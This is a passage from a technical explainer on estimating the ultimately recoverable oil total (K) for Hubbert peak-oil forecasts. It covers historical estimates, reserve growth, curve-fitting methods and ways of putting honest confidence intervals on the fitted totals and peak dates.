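The best-known dispute over K was about how much oil American companies would find with each foot of exploratory drilling. Zapp (1962), in the USGS bulletin *Future Petroleum Producing Capacity of the United States*, began with 1.86 million square miles of promising land and continental shelf. One well for every two square miles, averaging 6,000 feet deep, would total more than 5 billion feet. By the end of 1958 companies had drilled about 0.98 billion feet, less than a fifth of that, and had found at least 100 Gb of oil, probably about 120 Gb after allowing for growth in the known fields.

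If 100 Gb had been discovered, drilling had found an average of 102 barrels per foot. If that rate held, 5 billion feet of drilling would find 510 Gb. Starting from 120 Gb discovered, the same calculation gives about 610 Gb. Zapp's estimate of 590 Gb lies between the two.

Zapp knew the undrilled rock might be poorer, and wrote that at this point "estimation changes to conjecture". But he also gave reasons to think better technology could make up for poorer rock. Fracturing had made some formerly useless formations productive, and in 1957 companies discovered 20 new fields by retesting old dry holes. Zapp also pointed out that the share of exploratory wells that struck oil or gas had held steady. This is weaker evidence, because a well that finds a tiny field counts as much in this share as one that finds a field the size of East Texas.

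In a July 1962 letter quoted in Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*, Vincent McKelvey, who later became director of the USGS, called even 590 Gb conservative because it assumed that companies would recover only half of the oil in the ground. Recovering 75 to 85 percent would have raised the total to between 885 and 1,000 Gb. Hendricks (1963), in *Petroleum Geology of the United States*, also relied partly on footage but expected only 400 Gb of the 1,600 Gb originally in place to be economic to produce.

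Hubbert stopped averaging over the whole history of drilling. By 1967 he had divided the record into blocks of 100 million feet and credited each with the oil in the fields discovered in it, including their expected growth. The yield peaked at 276 barrels per foot in the third block, which included East Texas, and had since fallen to about 35. The average over all 1.52 billion feet drilled by then was still about 90 barrels per foot, two and a half times the current yield.

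If the yield falls exponentially, the oil still to be found equals the current yield divided by the rate of decline per foot. A curve through just the two figures of 276 and 35 barrels per foot falls by about 15 percent with every 100 million feet, which leaves only 21 Gb to find. Hubbert put the oil in known fields at 136 Gb, so the total would be 157 Gb. Hubbert himself concluded only that known fields held 68 to 85 percent of the total, which implies a K of 160 to 200 Gb. If the yield instead stayed constant at the latest figure of 35 barrels per foot, the rest of Zapp's 5 billion feet would bring the total to about 260 Gb, still far below 590 Gb.

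This analysis depended on the correction for growth. Recent discoveries had had little time to grow, so too small a correction would exaggerate the fall in yield. But the correction would have had to be two and a half times as large to bring the latest yield back up to the historical average.

Official estimates remained high for several years. In 1972 the USGS put the country's resource base of petroleum liquids, a much wider category than K, at 2,900 Gb. It explained that its estimates were the largest because they generally included the most ground favorable for exploration. A submission to the U.S. Congress in 1973–74 put the country's potential at 200 to 400 Gb. Soon afterwards, the official best estimate was that 144 Gb remained to be recovered. Adding the 106 Gb produced through 1974 gave a total of 250 Gb, less than half of Zapp's. Hubbert, who by then worked at the USGS but was speaking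 as an individual, still expected about 170 Gb without Alaska (Hubbert 1974, *Testimony to Hearing on the National Energy Conservation Policy Act of 1974*).

US cumulative production has since passed all of Hubbert's totals. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, puts it at 239 Gb by 2021 and concludes that Hubbert was wrong and the critics were right. Deming particularly credits Richard Gonzalez, who in 1957 cited a government figure of 300 Gb as reasonable. On the size of K, the production record supports Gonzalez over Hubbert. It supports Zapp less, because he expected undiscovered oil to place no limit on the growth of producing capacity for at least 10 to 20 years, and US production peaked eight years after the bulletin came out.

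### Why K keeps changing

One reason is reserve growth. When the developers of the Hibernia field off Newfoundland sought government approval, they expected to recover 563 million barrels over about 20 years. Production began in 1997. Jones and Willms report that cumulative production passed a billion barrels in December 2016, and that the operators then expected to continue producing until about 2040 and recover 1.6 billion barrels. Horizontal drilling accounts for part of the increase.

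Estimates for other fields have also grown since discovery, as Hibernia's did. Sorrell and Speirs cite a study in which estimates for 99 Canadian oil fields had grown by 97 percent. For onshore fields in the United States, estimates made 80 years after discovery are nearly seven times the original ones. Forecasters express this pattern as a growth function, the ratio of a field's estimated size at a given age to its estimated size at discovery. They multiply the estimates for recent discoveries by the appropriate ratio to make them comparable with those for older fields.

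Part of the growth comes from American companies' cautious practice of reporting only proved reserves. Zapp checked the effect using the production capacity of American wells, which was about 3.6 Gb a year at the start of 1957. If that capacity declined by 7.5 percent a year without further drilling, existing wells would eventually yield more than 45 Gb, compared with official proved reserves of 30.4 Gb.

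Bookkeeping can't explain all of the growth in reserve estimates. "Proved and probable" estimates are supposed to be as likely to fall as to rise, yet such estimates for 186 giant fields outside the United States and Canada grew about as fast between 1981 and 1995 as American growth functions predicted. Estimates for newer fields may not grow as much, because modern seismic surveys may make the first estimates more accurate.

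In a mature country, growth in the estimated size of known fields can add more to the recoverable total than new discoveries. In its 1995 assessment, the USGS expected American fields found before 1992 to gain about 60 Gb over the next 80 years. In the same assessment, it estimated undiscovered conventional oil outside federal waters at about 30 Gb, as Oil & Gas Journal reported in *Partial U.S. Oil, Gas Resource Volumes Termed 'Astonishing'*. By 2012, the agency estimated that conventional fields would grow by a further 32 Gb, as Bailey (2012) reported in *USGS estimates U.S. reserves growth*.

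K also depends on the recovery factor, the share of the oil in a reservoir that eventually reaches the surface. In the 1970s, the Senate Finance Committee said that natural flow and ordinary pumping typically recovered 30 percent of a reservoir's oil, and methods such as water injection another 10 percent. It also said that many experts thought a further 10 to 20 percent might become recoverable. Raising the recovery factor from 40 to 60 percent would increase a field's recoverable oil by half.

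Higher prices make smaller fields and more expensive methods worthwhile, and they pay for the development of new methods. One such method is fracking, in which companies pump fluid into rock at high pressure to crack it, usually from horizontal wells. Fracking made it profitable to extract "tight oil" from shale and other rocks through which oil barely flows. According to Deming, US production rose from 1.8 Gb in 2008 to 4.0 Gb in 2018, above the 3.5 Gb of 1970.

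Finally, K can change with the kinds of oil people count. "Conventional" oil has no standard definition. Sorrell and Speirs include liquids from natural gas but exclude oil sands, extra-heavy oil and shale oil. Hubbert included only crude oil in his 1956 world total of 1,250 Gb. His 1956 paper also gives 1,000 Gb for American oil shale, a rock that producers must heat to make oil, and up to 800 Gb for the world's tar sands. Including both would have more than doubled K.

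A narrower definition of what counts as recoverable can also lower K, even when the amount in the ground is unchanged. Early estimates of the world's coal came to about 6,000 billion metric tons. Leaving out seams too thin or too deep to mine reduced this to about 5,000 billion. Assuming that miners would leave half of the rest in the ground reduced it to the roughly 2,500 billion that Hubbert used.

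### How the world total grew

| Year | Source of the estimate | World K (Gb) | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Hubbert | 1,250 | Crude oil |
| 1974 | Hubbert | 1,350–2,100 | Crude oil |
| 2000 | USGS | 3,345 | Conventional oil, including liquids from natural gas |
| 2008 | International Energy Agency (IEA) | 3,577 | Conventional oil, including liquids from natural gas |
| 2009 | Range of estimates in Sorrell and Speirs | 2,000–4,300 | Conventional oil, with varying definitions |

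Between 1956 and 2008, estimates of K rose by about 45 Gb a year on average. Part of the increase comes from the wider definition, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Even so, a forecaster who treats the newest estimate as final repeats a mistake that earlier forecasters made. By Sorrell and Speirs's figure, each additional 78 Gb delays the peak by a year. If the estimate of K kept rising by 45 Gb a year, the predicted peak would therefore move back by more than half a year every year, even if the model were otherwise perfect.

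The time horizon also affects these totals. AAPG Explorer's *USGS sees 20 percent hike* explains that the 2000 assessment covered oil that might be added to reserves outside the United States over the next 30 years, not all the oil people will ever extract. Sorrell and Speirs found that reserve growth since then had roughly matched the assessment's assumptions, although some analysts called it discredited. Sorrell and Speirs were more doubtful about the IEA's figure because it relied heavily on enhanced recovery, which would take decades.

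The highest value of K in the 2009 range is about twice the lowest, but it leaves 3.6 times as much oil still to be produced, and that remainder determines the peak date. The world had produced 1,128 Gb by the end of 2007, so the lowest total left about 870 Gb and the highest about 3,170 Gb.

Later data rule out the bottom of the range, at least under a broad definition of oil. Using BP's figures for 2016, Jones and Willms add 1,423 Gb of past production to 1,707 Gb of proved reserves and get 3,130 Gb, not counting new discoveries or reserve growth. This is a useful lower bound only if the reported reserves are real, and Sorrell and Speirs regard those of the OPEC countries as uncertain. At the other extreme, Deming gives the world's "ultimate resource" as about 10,000 Gb without saying how much of it is recoverable, so the figure should not be used as K.

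### The economists' objection

If K depends on price and technology, it may be a mistake to treat it as an input. The economist Morris Adelman wrote that the amount of a mineral left in the ground was "unknown, probably unknowable and ultimately unimportant", and that only cost and price matter. Producers stop when the next barrel costs more than it will sell for. K is then the total they have extracted, which nobody can know in advance. Sorrell and Speirs cite critics, including the energy analyst Michael Lynch, who reject the assumptions that past discovery or production reveals K reasonably well and that later changes in costs, prices and technology will hardly affect it.

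The dispute is older than Hubbert's forecast. In 1949 the geologist A. I. Levorsen told a United Nations conference that an undiscovered oil pool exists only as an idea in a geologist's mind. Hubbert called this metaphysical, since the quantity of oil in the ground does not depend on anyone's opinion. Deming replies that we can only ever have opinions about the quantity. Both are right, but about different quantities. Nature fixed the amount of oil in the rocks, while K is the part of it that people will be able to extract and will choose to. Weak demand can therefore reduce K. Pennsylvania's anthracite production rose and fell along a nearly symmetric curve, but it fell because customers stopped wanting the coal, and much of it is still in the ground.

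So the objection holds against any K presented as a fact of geology, but K still has an upper limit. The oil in place is finite, and whatever the price of oil, a field stops being a source of energy when extracting a barrel takes more energy than the barrel contains.

The timing of a peak also depends less on how much oil exists than on how fast producers can extract it. Sorrell and Speirs quote the industry saying that the size of the tap matters, not the tank. The 60 Gb of growth the USGS expected over 80 years averages 0.75 Gb a year, less than a third of US production in 1955. But the logistic formula treats all barrels alike, however slowly they can be extracted. Adding 60 Gb to Hubbert's 150 Gb in 1956 would have delayed the calculated peak by about nine years, even if most of the extra oil could not have reached the market until long afterwards.

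Hubbert similarly argued in 1956 that secondary recovery was too slow to affect the date of the peak and would mainly soften the decline. This was sound for the 1970 peak, but it fails as a general rule because some new oil can be extracted quickly. Fracking, for example, helped to more than double American production in a decade. A forecaster therefore needs evidence that a particular resource will be slow to extract before leaving it out of K on those grounds.

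### Putting K into a forecast

A forecast should first name the liquids and the territory it covers, and the production data must cover the same ones. In January 1956, US proved reserves were 30.0 Gb of crude oil but 35.4 Gb with natural gas liquids included. Combining a K for all liquids with a production record for crude alone would put the predicted peak too late.

The ultimately recoverable total, K, should be a range, and it should probably extend further upward than downward, because past estimates have more often been too low than too high. When a forecaster builds the range from separate fields or regions, adding up all the low estimates makes its low end too pessimistic. If ten independent fields each have a 10 percent chance of falling short of their low estimate, the chance that all ten fall short is one in ten billion. Drawing a random value for each field, adding the values,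 and repeating this many times gives a better range, as long as the draws allow for errors that affect every field at once.

Each value of K should also come with the price and technology it assumes. One case might include only oil that companies can extract profitably today, another might assume a higher recovery factor, and a third might add a resource such as tight oil, with an estimate of how quickly it could come into production. If a new technique makes more oil recoverable, readers can see which case it affects and recalculate the peak date.

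## Fitting the curve and putting an interval on the result

A forecaster can estimate K, τ and the peak date together by fitting the curve to past production, instead of taking K from geologists. Production records are noisy, so each estimate needs an interval, but many published fits omit it. Sorrell and Speirs complain that Campbell and Heapes's country-by-country atlas of world oil depletion gives no confidence intervals.

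### Three ways to fit one curve

Hubbert linearization turns the logistic curve into a straight line. Dividing both sides of the logistic equation by Q gives

P/Q = r − (r/K)Q

The procedure is as follows.

1. Add up production from the first barrel onward to get Q for every year.
2. Divide each year's production, P, by Q.
3. Plot P/Q against Q, and drop the early years if they scatter too widely to show a line.
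4. Fit a straight line by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible.
5. Read off r where the line meets the vertical axis and K where it meets the horizontal axis.
6. Put K, τ = 1/r and one known value of Q into the date formula to get the peak.

The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes made this method popular in the 2000s, and it needs only a spreadsheet. But the line contains no dates, so the forecaster has to force the curve through one chosen year, usually the first or last, to place it in time, as Jones and Willms point out in *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil*.

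Fitting the logistic to cumulative production avoids that choice. Jones and Willms rearrange the date formula, which for any fixed K gives a straight line in time:

ln(K/Q − 1) = (t_m − t)/τ

1. Choose a trial value of K, larger than the latest Q.
2. Calculate ln(K/Q − 1) for every year and fit a straight line to it against time. The slope gives τ, and the line crosses zero at the peak date.
3. Draw the S-curve with these values and add up the squared differences between it and the recorded Q.
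4. Repeat for many values of K, and keep the one with the smallest sum.

Statistical software can also adjust K, τ and t_m together. It starts from the user's guesses and changes them step by step until the sum of squares stops falling. Poor starting guesses can lead to a poor answer, so it helps to try several sets.

The remaining method fits the slope of the logistic to yearly production:

P(t) = (K/τ) × u / (1 + u)², where u = e^(−(t − t_m)/τ)

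1. Guess K, τ and t_m.
2. Calculate P for every year and add up the squared differences from recorded production.
3. Let the software adjust all three numbers until the sum is as small as possible.

This fit doesn't use cumulative production at all, so an error in the estimate of early output can't affect it.

If production followed a logistic curve exactly, the three methods would give the same K. They give similar values for the United States, where production had been falling for decades. For crude oil and natural gas liquids up to 2007, Sorrell and Speirs got 257 Gb from a fitted logistic curve and about 260 Gb from linearization, although the label on their linearization graph reads nearly 270. The country had already produced 227 Gb by then, which left little room for the estimates to differ.

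### The same history with different totals

The methods disagree much more on world production, which had not peaked when researchers fitted it. Jones and Willms applied linearization and the cumulative fit to BP's figures for 1965 to 2016. Sorrell and Speirs applied the cumulative and yearly fits to world production up to 2007. They give K as a percentage of past production, and these percentages are converted to Gb in the table using their total of 1,128 Gb. The table also includes the peak calculated from each pair of K and r.

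| Fit | K (Gb) | r (a year) | Peak date | Peak rate (Gb a year) | Actual rate in the last year of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearization, Jones and Willms | 1,740 | 7.0% | about 1995 | 31 | 35 |
| Cumulative, Jones and Willms | 1,922 | 6.2% | 2001 | 30 | 35 |
| Cumulative, Sorrell and Speirs | 1,450 | 7.3% | about 1990 | 26 | 31 |
| Yearly, Sorrell and Speirs | 1,861 | 5.9% | about 2000 | 27 | 31 |

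Changing the method moves K by about 180 Gb in the first pair and by about 410 Gb in the second. All four totals are also far too low, because production to 2016 plus proved reserves already came to 3,130 Gb. With K at 1,740 Gb, only 317 Gb would have remained after 2016, or nine years of production at that year's rate. Sorrell and Speirs rejected their own results as implausible for a similar reason, since about 2,370 Gb had already been discovered by 2007.

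Comparing the last two columns checks the fit without an estimate of reserves. In every row, the fitted curve's peak production is lower than what the world was already producing.

This failure is hard to see on a graph of cumulative production. Jones and Willms's S-curve typically differs from the recorded totals by 19.6 Gb, and they remark that the fit looks very good. In 2016 the curve is about 50 Gb below the true total, an error of less than 4 percent. But its slope implies production of only about 24 Gb that year, when the world produced 35 Gb. Anyone who fits cumulative data should therefore also plot the yearly production that the fit implies.

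The linearized data have a similar problem. The correlation between P/Q and Q is strong, at −0.91, but the 2016 point is nearly twice as high as the fitted line. P/Q fell quickly in the early decades of the data, which makes the line so steep that it reaches zero at a much lower Q than the recent points would.

The totals are probably low mainly because world production grew much more slowly after the oil crises of the 1970s. Sorrell and Speirs note that a fitted logistic runs too high after 1973 because the equation has no term for an embargo, so the slowdown counts as depletion and lowers K.

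The methods disagree because they give different weight to the years in which production departs from the logistic. Linearization is sensitive to early years, when Q is small and a modest change in production changes P/Q substantially. The yearly fit gives most weight to large errors in barrels, which tend to occur when production is high. In a cumulative fit, a departure in one year affects every later point as well.

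### Twenty noisy points

Even when production really is logistic, random noise can leave K very uncertain. An invented example can show how uncertain, because its true K is known.

Suppose a region will eventually produce 200 Gb and has an r of 6 percent a year. A forecaster has twenty observations, evenly spaced as cumulative production rises from 20 to 60 Gb (10 to 30 percent of the total). Over that range, the true value of P/Q falls from 0.054 to 0.042. Each observation has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.004, equivalent to roughly 8 percent of production.

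The standard error of a fitted slope measures how much the slope would vary from one set of noisy data to another. It equals the scatter divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the Q values from their mean. Here it is 0.004/54.3, or 0.000074. The true slope is −r/K, or −0.0003. With twenty points, a 95 percent range extends 2.1 standard errors to each side.

To turn a slope into K, start at the middle of the data, where Q is 40 Gb and P/Q is 0.048, and follow the line down to zero:

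K = 40 + 0.048 / (size of the slope)

If the fitted line happens to match the true one, the limits are these.

| Line | Slope | K (Gb) | r (a year) | Peak rate (Gb a year) | Years to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest in the 95% range | −0.00045 | 146 | 6.6% | 2.4 | 5 |
| True line | −0.00030 | 200 | 6.0% | 3.0 | 14 |
| Shallowest in the 95% range | −0.00015 | 371 | 5.4% | 5.0 | 31 |

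So a peak five years away and one 31 years away are both consistent with the data, even though the model is exactly right and the errors are perfectly well behaved. This calculation counts only error in the slope and ignores error in the average level of P/Q, but in this example including the level error moves each limit for K by less than 1 Gb.

The interval is lopsided, extending 54 Gb below the true total and 171 Gb above it. The range for the slope is symmetric, about 50 percent either way, but K depends on one divided by the slope. Making the line 50 percent steeper cuts the distance to where it crosses the horizontal axis by a third, while making it 50 percent less steep doubles that distance. An interval written as K plus or minus a fixed amount will therefore usually put the upper limit too low.

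If the scatter doubles to 0.008, the range for the slope runs from −0.00061 to just above zero. The steepest slope in that range gives a K of 119 Gb and a peak that has just arrived. The range also includes a level line, which never reaches the horizontal axis, so the fit puts a lower limit of about 119 Gb on K but no upper limit.

### Why K and τ are hard to separate before the peak

In the logistic equation, K appears only in the factor that slows growth, which has little effect until much of the resource has been extracted. A larger K reduces that effect further, but a slightly lower r brings the whole curve back close to the data.

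The true and shallow lines in the table illustrate this trade-off. They cross in the middle of the data and differ by only 0.003 in P/Q at either end, less than the scatter of a single observation. Beyond the data they separate quickly, and the shallow line's production curve peaks two-thirds higher and 16 years later than the true one.

A fit that overestimates K also underestimates r, and therefore overestimates τ. Both errors delay the predicted peak. If r stayed at 6 percent, a K of 371 Gb would put the peak 27 years ahead instead of 31.

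More data help mostly by covering more of the curve. The next table still uses twenty points and the original scatter of 0.004 but spreads the points over more of the region's history.

| Data run from 20 Gb to | Share of K extracted | 95% range for K (Gb) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 Gb | 30% | 146–371 |
| 100 Gb | 50% (the peak) | 171–249 |
| 140 Gb | 70% | 182–225 |

Hubbert thought linearization was likely to be reliable only after more than a third of the resource had been produced. The figures in the table are roughly consistent with this, but the rule is hard to apply. Sorrell and Speirs cite the econometricians Pesaran and Samiei, who objected that nobody can tell when a third has been produced without already knowing K.

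An independent estimate of K solves most of the problem. If the forecaster in the example knew that K was 200 Gb, the same twenty points would determine r to within about 4 percent and put the peak 13.6 to 14.7 years ahead. The production record contains better information about the time constant than about the total, so before the peak it makes more sense to estimate K from geology and discoveries, try several values, and fit τ for each.

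R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, is not much help in choosing K because it changes little as K varies. Sorrell and Speirs report that Cavallo rebuilt Hubbert's 1956 data and found that R² changed only from 0.9946 to 0.9991 as K varied from 150 to 600 Gb. Cleveland and Kaufmann, using American production up to 1988, found a change from 0.9880 to 0.9909 for K between 160 and 250 Gb.

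The fits in Cavallo's figures differ somewhat more than critics suggest when they cite them to show that very different totals fit equally well. The share of variation left unexplained differs by a factor of six, from 0.54 to 0.09 percent, which would be a large difference if each year's error were independent. R² is close to 1 in both cases because almost any rising curve explains most of the variation in a rising series. The remaining difference may mean little if the errors are correlated, and standard software usually assumes, wrongly, that they are independent.

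### Why computed intervals are too narrow

The usual formulas for a standard error assume that the errors in different observations are independent. Cumulative production violates this assumption because each year's total includes the output of all earlier years. If a strike cuts output by 1 Gb in 1980, cumulative production is 1 Gb lower in that year and every later one, and the formulas treat this single shortfall as dozens of independent errors.

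Errors are serially correlated when part of each year's error carries over into the next. If 90 percent carries over, 52 yearly observations contain about as much information for estimating an average as three independent ones.

Sorrell and Speirs's two world fits show the effect on K. The standard error is 17 Gb for the cumulative fit and 60 Gb for the yearly fit. Summing the yearly figures adds no information about the world's oil, so most of the cumulative fit's extra precision must be spurious. The usual 95 percent intervals, about two standard errors either way, are 1,416 to 1,483 Gb for the cumulative fit and 1,744 to 1,978 Gb for the yearly fit. They don't overlap, even though both fits use the same production history.

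Yearly production is also affected, though less. A recession or a period of high prices keeps production on one side of the curve for several years. Sorrell and Speirs found significant serial correlation in the residuals of their yearly fit, so 60 Gb is also too small.

Smoothing the data before fitting the curve makes the interval less reliable. A five-year running average spreads each year's error over five points, so neighboring points share most of their errors. The graph looks cleaner and the computed interval shrinks, but smoothing adds no information about K.

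Linearization has a further problem because Q appears on both axes. Ordinary regression assumes that all the error is vertical, but on this plot an error in Q moves a point sideways and changes its height. Jones and Willms, for example, take cumulative production in 1966 from an earlier estimate of 185 Gb. If the true figure were 20 Gb higher, P/Q would fall by 10 percent at the start of the data but by only 1.4 percent in 2016. The line would become flatter and K would rise.

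Dividing by Q also makes the scatter uneven. An error of 0.1 Gb in yearly production moves P/Q by 0.005 when Q is 20 Gb, but by less than 0.002 when Q is 60 Gb. Least squares weights the two points equally, so the early years get too much influence on the slope. The textbook interval requires normally distributed errors, but Sorrell and Speirs conclude that errors on this plot can't be normally distributed throughout.

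Jones and Willms don't give an interval for their linearization, but their correlation and number of points are enough to calculate a rough one of about 1,600 to 1,900 Gb. This interval excludes the 1,922 Gb from their cumulative fit, and its upper end is more than 1,200 Gb below production plus proved reserves.

Choosing which years to fit adds uncertainty that the standard error doesn't include. If a forecaster drops points until the rest form a line, the standard error will be small because of that selection. Repeating the fit with several starting years and reporting all the results at least shows how much the forecast depends on the starting year.

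All these intervals also assume that the logistic is the right curve, so they cover only the error in K that comes from noise in the data. The choice of curve can matter more than the noise. In 1962 Moore fitted a Gompertz curve to Hubbert's American data, and it fit about as well as the logistic but gave almost twice Hubbert's total.

### Getting a more honest interval

The easiest improvement is to fit yearly production instead of cumulative production, then plot the residuals (each year's actual production minus the fitted value) against time. The standard error formulas assume that the residuals scatter irregularly around zero. If they stay above or below zero for long runs, the calculated standard error is too small. The Durbin–Watson statistic measures this serial correlation. It is near 2 when successive residuals are unrelated, and a value below 1 is a sign of strong correlation.

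Forecasters can then include the correlation in the model. They can estimate what fraction of each year's error carries over into the next, subtract that fraction of the previous year's value from each observation and each prediction, and refit the curve to what is left. Alternatively, they can add the previous year's production to the equation as an explanatory variable.

Sorrell and Speirs tried the second method on world production. R² rose from 0.978 to 0.992 and most of the serial correlation disappeared. But K was no longer a parameter in the equation, and the standard error of one coefficient was seven times the coefficient. To estimate a total, they had to assume that production peaked in 2007 and would decline symmetrically, which gave about 2,350 Gb. Most of that figure comes from the assumption, since a symmetric peak in 2007 makes K about twice what had been produced by then,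 regardless of the fit.

Correcting the standard error is also not enough if the correlation comes from something missing in the model, such as low prices or a quota. The estimate of K is then wrong too, and even a wider interval around it may miss the true value.

Pesaran and Samiei (1995), in *Forecasting Ultimate Resource Recovery*, dealt with both problems for the United States without Alaska and Hawaii. Robert Kaufmann had earlier fitted a logistic curve and then used prices and quotas to explain the misses. Pesaran and Samiei objected that the first step had already fixed K without taking economic conditions into account. They estimated everything together and let K itself vary:

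K at time t = A × e^(B·X)

Here X is a list of conditions at that time, including oil prices, the price of oil relative to gas, and the share of capacity that Texas regulators allowed producers to use. B measures how strongly each condition affects K. If every entry in B is zero, K is constant, like the fixed total in Hubbert's model. The model also includes production in the two previous years to remove the serial correlation.

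Sorrell and Speirs report that the model explained over 98 percent of the variation in yearly production from 1948 to 1990. Under 1990 conditions, K was estimated at 209 Gb, with a 95 percent interval of 188 to 229 Gb. Pesaran and Samiei got lower totals from versions of Hubbert's model without economic factors.

This interval, about 10 percent either way, is more believable than the intervals for the world, because production was well past its peak and the model allowed for the correlation and at least some of its causes. But it is an interval for K at 1990 prices and technology, so it makes no allowance for a change like fracking. Few others had taken this much care with the statistics. Sorrell and Speirs name only a handful of exceptions, including Wiorkowski's 1981 critical review of fossil fuel estimates.

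Two general techniques can produce better intervals without an economic model. One is profile likelihood, which measures how much worse the fit becomes as K moves away from its best value.

1. Fix K at a trial value.
2. Find the τ and t_m that fit best with that K, and record the sum of squared misses.
3. Repeat for a wide range of K.
4. Keep every K whose sum of squares is not much larger than the smallest one. Statistical tables give the allowed increase.

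The interval can be lopsided, as it should be, and it shows when the data put no upper limit on K. In the invented example, the 95 percent interval includes every K that raises the sum of squares by less than about 25 percent. With the doubled scatter, even a level line, which means an unlimited K, raises it by only 23 percent, so the interval has no upper limit. Jones and Willms's search over K already does nearly all the calculation needed, but they keep only the best value, and finding an interval requires the whole graph of error against K.

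Each K on the graph also has its own best τ and t_m, so the range of peak dates comes from these matched sets. Combining the largest K with the smallest τ would give a date that no good fit supports. *Quis pendit ipsa pretia* (2011), a study of Facebook's valuation, applied a related procedure to the number of users at which the site would stop growing. It calculated upper limits for K at 80 and 95 percent confidence, held K at each limit, and refitted the other two parameters. The same steps would give an oil forecaster a high case whose growth rate still matches past production.

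Profile likelihood in its simplest form still assumes independent errors. A block bootstrap relaxes that assumption by reusing the actual misses.

1. Fit the curve to yearly production and record each year's miss.
2. Cut the series of misses into blocks of, say, five to ten consecutive years.
3. Draw blocks at random, allowing repeats, until they fill the length of the record.
4. Add them to the fitted curve to make an artificial history, and fit the curve again.
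5. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the K values and peak dates.

Keeping the years of a block together preserves most of the correlation between them. Drawing single years would destroy that correlation and make the interval narrow again. But the method needs a long record, because fifty years yield only five ten-year blocks, and the artificial histories can't contain a shock larger than any in the real one.

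These techniques don't remove doubt about the shape of the curve. A forecaster can show part of that doubt by repeating the analysis with other fitting methods and other curves and reporting the full range of results. In Sorrell and Speirs's world fits, the interval from the fit to cumulative production is 67 Gb wide. The range from the bottom of that interval to the top of the one from the fit to yearly production is 562 Gb, and its upper end is still well below the amount of oil already discovered.

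### Looking the interval up in a table

Some forecasters use ready-made tables instead. In a passage on these tables in *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, the physicist Theodore Modis says that forecasters usually give no uncertainties for S-curves because no theory exists for calculating them.

The tables come from Debecker and Modis (1994), *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. They generated logistic curves with known parameters, added random noise, and fitted a logistic to only part of each curve. From about 35,000 such fits, they tabulated how far the fitted ceiling, growth rate and midpoint tended to be from the true values. For cumulative production, the ceiling is K and the midpoint is the peak date.

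To use a table, the forecaster needs the share of the curve that the data cover, the typical error of each data point, and a confidence level. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 percent, the error in the ceiling will be under 20 percent with 90 percent confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the same 20 percent limit but with 95 percent confidence.

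The error of each point is hard to estimate because it has to measure how far actual values deviate from the logistic, which accurate record-keeping doesn't reduce. Modis gives the example of the Second World War, which had years without Nobel prizes. The count of zero is exact but far below the trend. He concedes that forecasters can usually estimate such errors only roughly.

The share of the curve covered is also uncertain, because it depends on K. If a region appears to have produced 30 percent of its total but the true K is 30 percent larger than the fitted K, it has produced only 23 percent, and the forecaster should have used a row of the table with wider errors.

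Modis also warns that fitted logistic curves tend to level off too early and too low, and that noisier data make this worse. He compensates by fitting several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling, within reason. This may well improve the estimate, but the tables describe the errors of a single fit, so their confidence levels no longer strictly apply to the highest of several.

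Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, applied the tables to American oil, using data through 2018. He fitted separate logistics to the cumulative production of fracked and conventional oil.

| US oil | Share of the curve covered | 95% range for the ceiling | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventionally produced | 85% | ±2.8% | June 1976, ±3 months |
| Fracked | 30% | ±30% | February 2021, ±1.5 years |

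The real uncertainty for conventional oil is probably larger than the 2.8 percent range. The fit uses cumulative monthly data, in which each month's error carries over into all later months, and random noise added to simulated points doesn't reproduce that. There is still good reason to expect a fairly narrow range, because the data cover almost a century and the curve is mostly complete and fits the cumulative record closely.

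US production peaked about six years before the fitted midpoint of June 1976. The three-month uncertainty describes how precisely the data locate the middle of the best-fitting symmetric curve, and is not a margin of error for the year of highest production.

For fracked oil, a range of 30 percent either way probably sets the upper limit too low. In the invented example, where the data covered a similar share of the curve, the range ran from 27 percent below the true total to 85 percent above it. The two cases have different noise, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the asymmetry comes from the shape of the curve and should appear in both.

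The fitted curve for fracking predicts that output will fall from about 3 Gb in 2020 to 0.65 Gb in 2030, then by about 25 percent a year through the 2030s. The 30 percent range allows for a somewhat larger or smaller bell curve, but not for a long plateau or a second wave of drilling.

Modis accepts this limitation because he regards logistic growth as a natural law that only unprecedented events can break. He treats fracking as such an event, comparable to a mutation in a species, and so gives it a separate curve. This keeps the interval for conventional oil narrow, but it would not have helped someone fitting total US production in 2008. The original curve was by his estimate already 80 percent complete, and the forecaster needed an interval wide enough to include the oil that fracking was about to add.

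## Testing the fit on withheld and simulated data

An interval calculated from the fitted years can't show whether production will keep following the curve after those years. To test this, a forecaster can withhold the later part of a record, forecast it from the earlier part, and compare the forecast with the withheld data. The forecaster can also run the method on a simulated production history whose total is known.

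A close fit can't replace these tests, because cumulative production never falls and almost any rising curve fits it closely. For the invented region from the previous section, which has a K of 200 Gb, the logistic curve fits noise-free data perfectly, with an R² of 1, over the years when extraction rises from 10 to 30 percent of K. Over the same years, an exponential curve, which has no upper limit, has an R² of about 0.999. Even a straight line, which implies constant yearly production, reaches about 0.99.

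R² also doesn't show which years a curve fits poorly. Two curves can have the same R² even if one fits the early decades well and the other fits the recent years, which matter more for a forecast.

Statisticians often compare models with Akaike's information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter to discourage needlessly complicated curves. The logistic and the Gompertz have three parameters each, so their penalties are equal and the comparison depends only on which curve fits the data more closely.

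### Refitting from earlier dates

Sorrell and Speirs tested linearization on ten oil regions, each a country or a group of countries. The data came from a commercial database, so they had to identify the regions only by letter. For each region they plotted P/Q against Q up to 2007 and fitted a line to each stretch where the points looked straight. Each line is a forecast that someone could have made at the time.

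Two estimates counted as consistent if they differed by less than 20 percent of the oil discovered by 2007. The table gives each estimated total as a percentage of the region's production up to 2007, so any figure below 100 is certainly wrong.

| Region | Past its production peak? | Lowest total from an earlier line | Total from the latest line | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No earlier line | 132% | Yes |
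| B | No | 14% | 559% | No |
| C | No | 77% | 210% | No |
| D | Yes | No earlier line | 119% | Yes |
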